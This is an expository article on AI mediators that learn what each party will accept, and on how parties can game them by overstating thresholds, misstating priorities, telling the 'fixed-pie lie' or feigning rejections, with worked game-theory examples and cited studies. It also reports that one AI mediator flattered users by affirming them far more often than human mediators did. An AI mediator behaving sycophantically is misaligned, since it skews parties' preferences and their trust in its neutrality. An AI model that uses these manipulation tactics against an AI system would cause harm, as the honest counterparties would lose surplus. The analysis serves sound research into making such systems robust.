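# Strategic misreporting to an AI mediator that learns what each side will accept

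## How an AI mediator learns what each side will accept

In mediation, a third party helps others settle a dispute or strike a bargain but, unlike a judge or an arbitrator, cannot impose a result. The mediator talks with the parties, often with each in private, and may suggest terms. An AI mediator is a software system that fills this role by proposing deals, which take effect only if every party accepts them.

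Most recent systems of this kind run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they appeal partly because of their low cost. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 human mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversation with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Software can hold those conversations with all the parties at once. The parties themselves also increasingly use AI. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, observes that AI tools now assist human negotiators and sometimes replace them.

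An AI mediator must infer what each party will accept almost entirely from what the parties tell it and how they respond to its proposals. A party that understands this can try to mislead the mediator, for instance by claiming needs it does not have or rejecting an offer it would gladly accept. Whether this works depends on how the mediator learns.

### A buyer, a seller and a surplus of 60

Suppose a woman wants to buy a used machine from a man who no longer needs it. If they fail to agree, she will buy an equally good one from a dealer for 80, and he will sell his for scrap at 20. These outcomes are their fall-backs, which bargaining theorists together call the disagreement point. She would therefore pay him up to 80, and he would take 20 or more. These figures are their thresholds, the worst deals they would truly accept, which economists call reservation values. Each party normally knows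 its own threshold and can only guess at the other's.

Any price between 20 and 80 leaves both the buyer and the seller better off. At 50, the buyer saves 30 compared with the dealer's price, and the seller earns 30 more than the scrap merchant would pay. Each side's gain over its fall-back is called its surplus. The two surpluses add up to 60 at every price in the range, because raising the price by one moves one unit of surplus from the buyer to the seller.

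The 60 can be divided in many ways. Studies of AI mediators often use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their surpluses. For a price *p*, the product is (80 − *p*)(*p* − 20). It peaks at 900 when the price is 50, which is the Nash solution, and falls to 800 at a price of 40 or 60. However, a mediator can only calculate this from the preferences that the parties report or that it infers from their behaviour.

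The mediator's rule satisfies voluntary participation (economists say individual rationality) if no party ends up worse off than its fall-back. Here that means no price above 80 or below 20, which each side's right to refuse guarantees. A rule is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting its preferences. If the mediator names a price of 50 before hearing from anyone and asks each side for a single yes or no, the buyer does best to say yes if her threshold is above 50 and no if it is below, whatever the seller does. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the seller. This is the strong form of incentive compatibility; in the weak form, honesty is best only on average, and only when the others are honest too.

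The fixed price is safe from manipulation because it ignores everything the mediator might have found out about the parties, but for the same reason it can miss deals that would benefit both. If the buyer's threshold had been 45, she would have refused, and the two would have lost a surplus of 25. An AI mediator is meant to avoid such losses by learning about the parties before it makes a proposal. Once its proposals depend on what it has learned, though, a party can manipulate them.

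### The learning loop

The mediator starts without knowing either the 80 or the 20. It learns from what each party says ("I can't go above 60"), how they rate or rank possible terms, and which proposals they accept or reject. It uses these signals to fit an acceptance model for each party, which estimates the probability that the party would accept a given proposal.

A common textbook form for such a model is the logistic curve. It gives the probability that the buyer accepts a price *p* as 1 / (1 + e^((*p* − *t*)/*s*)), where *t* is the mediator's estimate of her threshold and *s* grows with its uncertainty. The sign of the exponent flips for the seller, who prefers higher prices. Suppose the mediator estimates from the conversations that her threshold is 70 and his is 35, with *s* at 5 for both. If it treats the two decisions as independent, a price of 65 has a 73% chance of being accepted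 by both, because he would almost certainly agree but she might well refuse. The price they are most likely to both accept is 52.5, where each has a 97% chance of accepting and the chance that both do is 94%.

That price is also the Nash solution for thresholds of 70 and 35, but only because the example is symmetrical. If the mediator is less sure about the buyer, so that the buyer's *s* is 10 and the seller's stays at 5, the price both are most likely to accept falls to about 49. The mediator leaves more room for the party it understands less well. Under this objective, a buyer who has been vague but has not lied gets a slightly better price. A mediator that maximised the Nash product of its two central estimates would still propose 52.5.

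Finding a proposal is trivial when the only term is a single price. A lease or partnership agreement has dozens of interacting clauses, so the mediator must generate whole drafts, score each one for every party and keep the most promising. It then proposes one or more drafts, and the parties respond. If the buyer accepts a price of 52.5, that is evidence that the buyer's threshold is at or above 52.5, while a refusal is evidence that it is lower. The mediator refits its models and repeats the process until the parties agree or one gives up.

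### Three systems that run parts of the loop

People struggle to give figures like 70 and 35 once a deal has several terms. Few could say how many units of benefit they would lose from a later delivery date. Erlich, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have widely criticised numerical utilities for human preferences, partly because of the mental effort they demand, and that people are assumed to find ranking outcomes easier. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool, can turn comparisons into numbers. It gives every option a hidden score *u*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is e^(*u*A) / (e^(*u*A) + e^(*u*B)). An option preferred to a rival in three comparisons out of four therefore scores about 1.1 higher. *GENEGO*, a paper on an agent that bargains for one side, uses this model to estimate the opponent's priorities from the dialogue.

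Mediator.ai, a commercial tool, rests on a similar idea. According to *mediator ai* (2026), from EarlyTerms, an online guide to new technology terms, Ian Clarke developed the tool and it became public around 20 April 2026. In *Show HN*, his launch post on the forum Hacker News under the username sanity, Clarke traced it to the prenuptial agreement that he and his then fiancée had worked out with a local mediator. The meetings helped, but he wanted a systematic way to turn them into a final text. Nash's solution seemed to offer one, but it needs a utility function from each party, which is a formula that assigns a number to any set of terms. Even experts struggle to write one for a real negotiation. Clarke observed that language models are poor at producing such numbers directly but good at comparing two drafts.

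Mediator.ai interviews each party to capture its preferences, and a language model then compares drafts to estimate how much each party values them. A genetic algorithm searches for better drafts by keeping a population of candidates, discarding those that score badly on the parties' estimated preferences, recombining and altering the rest, and repeating the process. The launch post gives no figures on how often real parties accepted the result. Because the language model judges drafts on each party's behalf, a false impression from the interview can bias every later comparison.

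Bergen and Kraus measured how well a language model can assess a person from a short conversation. They studied pre-mediation, the private talk in which a mediator prepares one party before the sides meet. Their system processes the conversation in a fixed sequence of modules, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A prediction module scores the user from 1 to 5 on eleven points, including the importance of each issue in dispute, frustration and trust in the mediator. A dialogue module uses the scores to decide what to ask next, and a critic module can send the dialogue module's messages back before the user sees them. A last module writes a one-page report for a human mediator.

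In the first study, 38 students each played a flatmate in a quarrel over chores, guests and quiet hours. They prepared for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI system and 18 with professional human mediators. The prediction module's final error in inferring preferences was 0.61, 36% lower than the human mediators' 0.95. The measure is root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large misses more heavily. The module became more accurate as the conversation went on.

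This is encouraging for the fitting step of the loop, but the samples were small and the dispute was invented. No deal followed the conversation, so the students had little to gain by shading their answers, and the 36% reflects how well the software works on people who are being more or less candid. The system also does not propose anything. It talks to only one party and has no information about the others' preferences. An operator can therefore run it for every party in parallel, but, as Bergen and Kraus acknowledge, it cannot find trades between them by itself.

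Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, to find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph stating and explaining their opinion. One language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, for example 32. A second, the personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system then uses these predictions to rank the candidates for each member.

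The system then simulates an election by combining the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and has a procedure for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Participants see one or several of the top statements, rank them and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft and rank new statements, and participants choose between the original winner and the revised one. In the 2024 experiments, a round on one question took about fifteen minutes.

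Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those of human mediators. When the researchers tested the system's components, they found that this advantage came mostly from the simulated election, which predicts what each person would like and then aggregates the predictions. The reward model learned to make these predictions from the rankings of earlier participants. Although it was small and dated, it predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose model of the time. General models have improved greatly since, so the comparison may no longer hold.

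Unlike the parties to the sale of a machine, participants in these experiments had no money at stake and could ignore a group statement they disliked. The reward model therefore predicts which of two statements a person would prefer, but doesn't estimate the point at which she would walk away. In a bargain over price, that point is the most valuable thing to know about her and the most tempting for her to conceal.

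### Where a false signal can enter

A misreport is any statement, rating or decision that a party gives the mediator to shift the mediator's proposals and that does not reflect the party's true preferences. In the simplest kind, a party misstates its threshold, as when the buyer says her limit is 60 but it is actually 80. Any system that asks about limits is vulnerable to this. Bergen and Kraus's software writes a report that sorts a party's wishes into non-negotiable points and areas of flexibility, so it could present an invented non-negotiable point to the human mediator as a finding.

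Stated priorities matter once the deal has more than one term. If the machine's delivery date is negotiable as well as its price, the mediator tries to learn which matters more to the buyer, so that it can favor her on that term and the seller on the other. She may claim to care about the date when she doesn't, so that she can get a lower price in exchange for conceding it.

The effect of exaggerated ratings depends on how the mediator uses them. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that adds up the strength of people's preferences may be more open to participants who dramatically overstate how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine instead aggregates rankings, which don't record strength. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a mediator that needs even less information. It asks each party only in which direction it would most like the current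 proposal to move. The paper proves that stretching or squeezing a party's utility scale doesn't change the result as long as the order of its preferences stays the same, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly it feels. A party could still report a false direction to this mediator, or a false ranking to the Habermas Machine.

The last way a party can mislead the mediator is through its decision on a proposal. In a feigned rejection, a party refuses a proposal that is better than its fall-back so that the mediator will offer better terms later. This can work because the mediator also learns from refusals. Unlike misleading talk, it risks losing the deal if no better offer comes.

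Talking to the mediator in private makes misreporting easier. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never dealt with each other directly, which Tessler and colleagues consider an advantage because people may share their true feelings more readily when nobody will judge them. But if a buyer misstates what dealers charge, the seller, who might know the real prices, isn't there to contradict the claim.

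### Lies, mistakes and changes of mind

Three buyers tell the mediator that they cannot pay more than 60. The first could pay 80 but wants a lower price. The second has not checked with the dealer and wrongly guesses that a replacement costs 60. The third had a firm offer at 60 elsewhere when she spoke, but has since lost it to another customer, so she would now pay up to 80. Only the first buyer has misreported, but the mediator receives the same statement from all three and will later find that each one's behaviour does not fit it.

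Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants what the reward model predicts about them, so that they can correct it, and having the system ask clarifying questions where it is unsure. These measures help the buyer who guessed wrong, but they also show the buyer who wants a lower price the mediator's current estimate and give that buyer another chance to push it down.

Some errors come from the mediator itself. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, which Tessler and colleagues raise as a fairness problem. This is also a problem for detecting lies, because a party whom the model has misread will seem to contradict herself, and a mediator looking for manipulation could penalise her for it.

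Preferences also change during mediation, possibly because of the mediator. In Bergen and Kraus's first study, students who prepared with the AI system rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward (by 0.20 on the five-point scale), while those who talked to a human mediator rated them less important (by 0.36). The researchers connect this with flattery. The AI system affirmed what the user had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. With revised prompts and 22 new students, the AI system's figure fell to 16.8%. The Habermas Machine's groups were less divided after deliberating than before. A rating that changes between the start and end of a session is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Some designs account for these changes. In *A Mediation Mechanism for Automated Negotiating Agents Whose Utility Changes over Time*, the mediator runs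 a genetic search over preferences that shift as the negotiation proceeds.

### One dispute or many

How much a party can gain from a misreport depends on how long the mediator retains it. If the buyer and seller meet once and the operator then deletes their acceptance models, a false signal can affect only the remaining proposals in that dispute. The mediator may make several more, but the buyer needs only one machine, so the dispute ends once the two sides agree.

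If the buyer is instead a firm that acquires machines every month through the same mediator, the mediator's acceptance model carries over from one purchase to the next. Refusing a price of 50 costs the firm a surplus of 30 today, but the refusal may be worth at least that much if it lowers the prices the mediator proposes for the rest of the year. The seller who is clearing out his workshop can't benefit in this way because he has no later sales to make.

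A mediator can also apply what it learns from some people to others. The Habermas Machine's reward model was trained on earlier participants' rankings and then used with new participants. Someone who ranks statements dishonestly in such a system slightly distorts its predictions for everyone who comes later, but benefits from that distortion only by returning or by belonging to a group whose members take part later.

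## Overstating needs and misstating priorities

Even a seller with no later sales can gain by misreporting, because a lie told before the first proposal can affect every proposal in that negotiation. The simplest such lie is about the threshold.

### Half a unit of price for each unit of exaggeration

Suppose the mediator looks for the price that both parties are most likely to accept, and its two logistic acceptance curves are equally steep. A small rise in the price makes the buyer less likely to accept and the seller more likely. On a logistic curve, the percentage change in a party's chance of accepting is proportional to its chance of refusing. At the best price the two percentage changes cancel out, so both parties are equally likely to refuse. The mediator therefore proposes the midpoint between its estimates of their thresholds, (*a* + *b*)/2, where *a* is the seller's threshold and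 *b* is the buyer's.

Each unit by which the buyer understates her limit lowers the price by half a unit. If the buyer honestly reports a limit of 80 and the seller honestly reports 20, the price is 50 and each has a surplus of 30. If the buyer instead claims a limit of 60 and the mediator believes her, the price falls to 40, which raises her surplus to 40 and lowers the seller's to 20. Her later behavior doesn't reveal the lie, since a buyer whose limit really was 60 would also accept 40. Switching to the Nash solution would not help the seller, because it gives the same price.

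How far the buyer can understate her threshold depends on the seller's. If he honestly reports 20, she could claim 25 and pay 22.5. But with an *s* of 5 on both curves, the mediator would predict only a 39% chance that both accept, compared with 96% when she claims 60. If the mediator gave up whenever its best proposal had less than an even chance, she could claim no less than about 29. She could also misjudge the seller. If his threshold is 30 because the scrap merchant pays more than she thought, her claim of 25 would be below his, the mediator would find no price that suits both, and she would lose the surplus of 25 she would have gained by reporting honestly.

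The seller can exaggerate too. The table shows the buyer's surplus, then the seller's, for each combination of three possible claims by each side. The mediator proposes the midpoint of the two claims, or declares failure if the buyer's claimed maximum is below the seller's claimed minimum.

| | Seller claims 20 (true) | Seller claims 40 | Seller claims 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer claims 80 (true) | 30 and 30 | 20 and 40 | 12.5 and 47.5 |
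| Buyer claims 60 | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 | 22.5 and 37.5 |
| Buyer claims 45 | 47.5 and 12.5 | 37.5 and 22.5 | No deal |

Whatever one side claims, the other can do better by lying than by telling the truth. If both exaggerate moderately, the effects cancel out and the price stays at 50. But each would prefer to exaggerate more while the other holds back. If both try this, with the buyer claiming he will pay at most 45 and the seller claiming he needs at least 55, there is no deal and they lose the whole surplus of 60.

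The mediator could propose 50 anyway. Each side would gain 30 by accepting, but the buyer would have to contradict her recent claim that she cannot pay more than 45. If parties came to expect such proposals, they would also have less reason to keep their claims moderate.

Alternatively, the mediator could discount the buyer's stated limit. If it estimated her real limit by averaging her claim with the dealer's price of 80, each unit of exaggeration would move the proposed price by only a quarter of a unit. A buyer who understood this would claim 40 to get the price that a claim of 60 brought before. Discounting also hurts honest buyers. When a buyer truthfully states a limit of 60, the mediator estimates it at 70. If the seller's threshold is 55, it then proposes 62.5. The buyer has to refuse, and a deal that would have left both sides slightly better off may fail.

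### When neither side knows the other's threshold

The buyer's best claim in the table depends on the seller's claim, which she normally cannot predict. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed the case where each party knows its own threshold but has only a rough idea of the other's. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. They trade if her offer is at least as high as his, and in the best-known version the price is halfway between the two. This is the same as the mediator's midpoint rule when each party states one number.

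Suppose the buyer's threshold *v* and the seller's threshold *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Given the other's strategy, neither side gains by changing its own.

The buyer's formula balances two effects. Given the seller's strategy, his asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If she raises her bid *b* slightly, she gains the deals in which his ask was just above her old bid, each worth *v* − *b* to her. But she also pays half the increase on every deal she would have made anyway, and the number of those deals is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The two effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning gives the seller's formula.

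On a scale of 0 to 100, a buyer with a threshold of 80 bids about 61.7 and a seller with a threshold of 20 asks about 38.3. Both exaggerate by 18.3, so the price is still 50, as it would be if both were truthful. A buyer at 50 and a seller at 30 lose a surplus of 20, because she bids 41.7 and he asks 45. In general, the two trade only if the buyer's threshold exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

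Half of all such pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% do. The failed deals are the ones with the least to gain, so about 84% of the possible surplus survives. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when thresholds are distributed this way and either side may refuse to take part, no equilibrium of any bargaining rule yields a higher average surplus. A better acceptance model therefore would not recover the lost surplus, even if the mediator calculated perfectly from the reports.

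This equilibrium is demanding because each party must work out what the other will do while the other does the same. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) instead models people who reason only one or two steps ahead, as participants in experiments tend to when a game is new to them. One-step thinkers assume that the other side's offers fall at random over the whole range, which makes them too optimistic, so they exaggerate more than in the equilibrium. Two one-step thinkers trade only if the gap between their thresholds is at least 1/2, which preserves half of the possible surplus. Two-step thinkers expect to face a one-step thinker, which makes them too pessimistic, so they exaggerate less. Two of them trade whenever the gap is at least 1/6 and preserve about 93% of the surplus, more than in the equilibrium. An operator could therefore see quite different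 losses from the same mediator, depending on who uses it.

The rule has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, with results that range from the best attainable to no gain at all, and calls this discouraging for the rule's practical use. People may do better in practice than the worst of these equilibria. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight laboratory experiments in which participants captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved broadly as the straight-line formulas predict.

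### Claiming to be less risk-averse

Suppose nobody can lie about fall-backs, because the dealer's quotation and the scrap merchant's offer have both been disclosed. The Nash solution still depends on how much each party values each additional unit of money, which a party can also misreport.

Suppose two parties must split 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first has square-root utility, so each additional unit is worth less to her than the one before. The second has linear utility, so every unit is worth the same to him. She is risk-averse, so she would accept a guaranteed 25 units instead of a coin toss between 0 and 100, while he would want 50.

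If both are honest, the Nash solution gives her the *x* that maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*), which is 33.3. Moving one unit from her to him after an equal split lowers her utility by about 1% and raises his by 2%, so the product grows. It reaches its maximum when the two percentages are equal, which happens when she has half as much as he does. If she claims that her utility is linear, the mediator maximises *x*(100 − *x*) instead, and she gets 50. By lying, she gets 16.7 more units and he gets 16.7 fewer.

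She can claim linear utility without knowing anything about him. If his utility were also a square root, and he reported it truthfully, the same claim would raise her share from 50 to 66.7. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two risk-averse parties divide a single good, each does best to claim linear utility whatever the other reports. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, presents this alongside a more general result for several goods. If the mediator already knows how each party ranks the possible bundles, each does best to claim the least risk-averse utility that fits its ranking. If both parties do this with a single good, they split it equally.

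A party might tell an AI mediator such a lie just by submitting false ratings. For example, a party who values 25 units half as much as 100 could rate 25 units a quarter as highly as 100. This particular lie does not affect the mediator in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, because that mediator ignores the strength of preferences.

The result that both parties should claim linear utility relies on a rule that they may claim to be risk-averse or indifferent to risk, but not to enjoy it. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why someone willing to lie about utility would follow that rule unless an arbitrator imposes it.

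The outcome changes if the second party in the example claims that small shares are nearly worthless to him and that 75 units give him only half the satisfaction of 100. The formula 1 − √(1 − *y*), where *y* is his share as a fraction of the whole, fits this claim. If the first party stays honest, the Nash solution now gives her 25 and him 75. Claiming linear utility no longer helps her. In Gómez's model, a coin toss for the entire 100 settles incompatible claims, and that toss is worth exactly as much to her as a certain 25. This result depends on the tie-breaking rule. A mediator that considered only definite splits would give her about 44 if she claimed linear utility.

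Gómez finds that, without the restriction, any division that gives the first party between 25 and 50 can be an equilibrium. Both parties like every division in that range at least as much as the coin toss. Which one they reach depends on who can commit to a claim first, whereas under the restriction the order makes no difference. The restriction also has a drawback, since it always leads to 50, the end of the range that favours the more risk-averse party. The developer of an AI mediator decides whether to impose the restriction, perhaps without noticing, when choosing which shapes of utility curve the software can fit.

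With several goods, parties can also misstate which bundles they prefer, and the best lie then depends on what the other side reports. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the outcome can still be good when both parties lie. One possible equilibrium is the division they would reach if they started with equal purchasing power and traded at market prices. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to groups and to parties who bring their own goods. He also suggested that a planner could steer people towards such outcomes by allowing only linear reports. However, each party must correctly anticipate the other's lie to reach them.

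### A liar who knows the other side

A party that knows the other's preferences can do far more damage. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2013) argued that under the Nash solution such a party can get almost any deal that both sides prefer to no agreement, just by declaring that every other deal would leave it worse off than no agreement.

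For example, suppose the mediator considers prices of 25, 50 and 75 for the machine. The buyer knows that the seller would accept any of them. She says she would rather go to the dealer than pay 50 or more. Only 25 then appears to benefit both parties, so the mediator proposes it. She gets a surplus of 55 and the seller gets 5. Armstrong showed that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is equally vulnerable to this kind of misreporting, as is a solution he had proposed himself. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is an alternative that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

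His follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, extends the argument to every rule that depends only on the fall-backs and the two parties' utilities. If one party is honest and the other knows her preferences, the other can get any deal that the rule would choose for her and some conceivable partner by claiming that partner's preferences. Agreeing on a rule in advance therefore only determines which deals the liar can choose from.

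The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. One party must be honest, the liar must know that party's preferences exactly, and the rule must treat the liar's reports as true. If both parties lie by ruling out every deal except their favourite, they usually reach no agreement. An AI mediator also makes the second assumption less likely to hold when it talks to each party in private, although its proposals can reveal information. Suppose a buyer has told the mediator that her limit is 80 and knows that it proposes midpoints. If it proposes 50, she can work out that its estimate of the seller's threshold is 20.

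A rule can satisfy Armstrong's theorem even if nobody gains by lying under it. One example is the "random dictator" rule, in which a coin toss decides which party chooses the deal alone. A liar can still pick from the menu, but each option is a gamble between the other party's favourite deal and a deal he names, so he does best by naming his true favourite. In the machine example, the price would be 20 or 80 with equal chances, averaging 50. When a deal has several terms, though, the winner of the toss takes everything, including things the loser values much more.

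Armstrong conjectured that only variants of the random dictator can withstand lying. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a fixed price of 50 that either side may refuse also withstands it. The conjecture holds at best for rules that depend only on utilities, which a fixed price does not. He also observed more broadly that a rule becomes more exploitable as it lets the parties gain more from trading.

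He lists four ways to respond. The parties can use a rule that is hard to exploit and give up most of the gains. They can try to discover the other side's true preferences from its history or reactions, or from its code if it is software. They can hide their own preferences. Or they can deal with many partners at once, so that no single lie works against all of them. One reader replied that people commonly use the last three, and that because many bargains recur, those who exploit others also face mistrust or attacks on their reputation. Another pointed out that the first is common too, since shops post prices without considering what a particular customer would pay. Ma, Song and Tong (2026), in *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest*, model online trading platforms that similarly post a price to a buyer and a payment to a seller, and learn only whether the trade took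 place.

### The fixed-pie lie

In a negotiation over several issues, a party can misstate its priorities without lying about the least it will accept. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) studied a form of this that leaves the victim feeling well treated.

In one example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at 5 dollars. She wants only the apples, which she values at 10 dollars each. If both are honest and aim for equal gains, she takes two apples and he takes the other apple and all the oranges. Each values their share at 20 dollars. If she instead pretends to like all fruit equally, as he does, a fair split seems to be three pieces each. She pretends to settle for the apples, which are worth 30 dollars to her. He gets the oranges, which are worth 15 dollars to him, and believes that this is half the total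 value.

Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie, because it presents the total value as fixed when a trade could increase it. The lie exploits people's known tendency to enter a negotiation assuming that the other side wants exactly what they want, which makes them readily believe someone who confirms it. The model also assumes that the victim seeks an equal and efficient deal, speaks honestly, and reveals preferences only in exchange for similar information.

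Gratch and colleagues cite an earlier proof that when the liar knows the other side's ranking of the issues and all the issues are equally large, the best lie is to claim the same ranking. They checked all 14,400 combinations of the two parties' rankings of five issues, once with issues that the parties could divide freely and once with issues that had to go whole to one side. Lying never hurt the liar in either version, and when the issues could be divided it always helped unless the two true rankings were the same.

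A party can gain a lot by misstating its priorities. Suppose one party weights five divisible issues 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other has the opposite weights. If both are honest and aim for equal point totals, each gets 10.5. If the first party instead reports the other's weights as her own, the issues she likes best appear to be worth the least to her, so she can claim her top three and part of the fourth as an equal share. She ends with 12.75 points and the other party with 7.5.

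To test whether people would fall for this, the researchers recruited 75 participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three conditions. All of them read a dialogue in which a hypothetical opponent asked about their preferences and then offered to divide a basket of fruit. The offer was the same for everyone, and only the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied. The opponent falsely claimed to share the participant's preferences in one condition, was honest about its own in another, and revealed nothing in the third.

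Among participants who met the lying opponent, 88% accepted the offer, compared with 58% for the honest opponent and 56% for the silent one. On a five-point scale, participants rated the offer's fairness at 3.73, 2.81 and 3.04 respectively. Trust ratings hardly differed. The honest opponent did worse than the liar because it revealed that it was keeping most of the extra value for itself. Each condition had only about 25 people, who imagined the negotiation and had no fruit or money at stake, so the percentages are rough. Still, the difference suggests that user satisfaction can be a misleading way to judge a mediator, since people deceived by this lie may sincerely report that the deal was fair.

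Gratch and colleagues also suggest catching the liar by offering her the reverse of her own proposal. The man could say that he will take the apples and she can have the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, the swap would make no difference to her.

### What the liar must know, and what a wrong guess costs

The liar in that example already knew what the other side wanted. A liar who does not know this has to find out, and the exchange of information constrains her. If she says too early that she likes apples best, and then learns that the other side likes them least, she must either take apples she does not want or admit that she lied.

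Gratch and colleagues simulated misstated priorities in a negotiation over five issues, which the two parties ranked in opposite order. The agent asked one to ten questions such as "do you prefer A to B?" and disclosed something about itself after each answer. Ten questions were enough to reveal the opponent's full ranking. The agent then made a single offer, which the simulated opponent accepted only if it looked fair. Two dishonest strategies were agreeing with every preference the opponent stated and disclosing whatever would help the opponent least. Both earned more than honesty when the agent asked few questions. Honesty earned the most at some intermediate numbers of questions, and agreeing with everything did best once the agent knew the full ranking.

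A mediator changes the problem again because the liar no longer makes the offer. If her stated ranking matches the other party's exactly, the mediator has no reason to give her the issues she secretly prefers. It might instead split every issue evenly, which in the five-issue case would give her 7.5 points rather than the 10.5 she would have got by being honest. Her stated priorities must therefore be close to the other party's but not identical.

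Adjusted Winner, a procedure for dividing property by the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor, shows how narrow that margin can be. Each party spreads 100 points over the items. Every item first goes to whoever gave it more points. The party with the higher total then hands over items, or fractions of items, until the two totals are equal.

Suppose two partners are closing a workshop and must divide a van and a lathe. The first gives the van 70 points and the lathe 30, and the second gives them 30 and 70. If both are honest, each gets the item they prefer, worth 70 points to them.

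If the first partner instead reports 31 for the van and 69 for the lathe, she still wins the van, by a single point, and he still wins the lathe. But her reported total is only 31 points, while his is 70. To equalize the totals, he must give her about 28% of the lathe, perhaps as a share of the sale price. Both totals then appear to be 50.4. In truth, her van and part of the lathe are worth about 78.4 points to her, while he does have 50.4. She gains 8.4 points by misreporting, and he loses 19.6. His loss is larger than her gain because part of the lathe has gone to the partner who values it less.

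If she has misjudged him by a few points, the lie fails badly. The table shows her true total for four possible reports, depending on how many points he honestly gives the van.

| Points she claims for the van | He gives it 30 | He gives it 35 | He gives it 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (true) | 70.0 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| 50 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| 40 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 26.1 |
| 31 | 78.4 | 22.4 | 24.2 |

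If he gives the van 35 points and she claims 31, he gets the van. She receives about three quarters of the lathe, which is worth 22.4 points to her, when honesty would have brought her 66.7. Claiming 50 for each item, as if she had no preference, is much safer and nearly as profitable as a successful claim of 31. It beats honesty in every column, and she needs to know only that he prefers the lathe. Business partners, flatmates or a divorcing couple will often know this much about each other, even if the mediator keeps every conversation private.

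The cautious lie also works only if he is honest. Suppose each partner knows the other's true weights and copies them to within a point. She reports 31 for the van and 69 for the lathe, and he reports 69 for the van and 31 for the lathe. The procedure gives her the lathe and him the van, and it makes no adjustment because both totals appear to be 69. Each partner gets the item they wanted less, which is worth 30 points to them, when honest reports would have given them both 70.

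## Rejecting acceptable proposals to change later ones

The lies described so far were all statements or ratings. A party can also feign rejection by refusing a proposal that is better than its fall-back. An exaggerated claim does the party no harm if the mediator believes it, but a feigned rejection gives up the proposed deal, so the party benefits only if later offers make up for that loss.

### A refusal that pays for itself

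The firm from the earlier example buys a machine every month through the same mediator, and its threshold is 80 each time. Every seller it meets has a threshold of 20, which the mediator knows. The mediator knows only that the firm's threshold lies between 20 and 100, with every value equally likely. The mediator proposes the price midway between 20 and the firm's expected threshold. The expected threshold is 60 at first, so the first price is 40.

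If the firm accepts, the mediator rules out every threshold below 40. The remaining thresholds average 70, so the price rises to 45. If the firm refuses, the mediator rules out every threshold above 40, the average falls to 30, and the price drops to 25. Suppose the mediator then keeps the new price for all later purchases.

| The firm's response to 40 | Surplus now | Surplus on each later purchase | Total |
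|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts (honest) | 40 | 35 | 40 + 35*D* |
| Refuses (feigned) | 0 | 55 | 55*D* |

*D* is the number of later purchases, each weighted by how much the firm cares today about a gain at that date. If the firm expects eleven more purchases and counts them all in full, *D* is 11. If each purchase counts for a fraction δ of the one before and the series has no fixed end, *D* is δ/(1 − δ). δ can also represent the chance that the firm will use the same mediator again. The firm gains from feigning when *D* exceeds 2, which in a series with no fixed end requires δ to be above two thirds.

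With *D* at 11, feigning raises the firm's earnings from 425 to 605 and cuts the sellers' combined earnings from 295 to 55. The sellers' loss of 240 exceeds the firm's gain of 180 by 60, which is the surplus from the first deal that never took place. The firm's later behaviour doesn't reveal that it feigned, since a firm with a true threshold of 30 would also refuse 40 and then accept 25 every month.

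The less a firm would gain from the first purchase, the fewer later purchases it needs to recover what it loses by falsely refusing. A firm with a threshold of 50 gives up 10 by refusing the first price and then saves 20 on each later purchase, so one later purchase more than covers the loss. A firm with a threshold of 100 gives up 60 and needs three later purchases to recover it. If the acceptance model treated refusals as partly random, it would change less after one refusal, so a firm might have to refuse several times.

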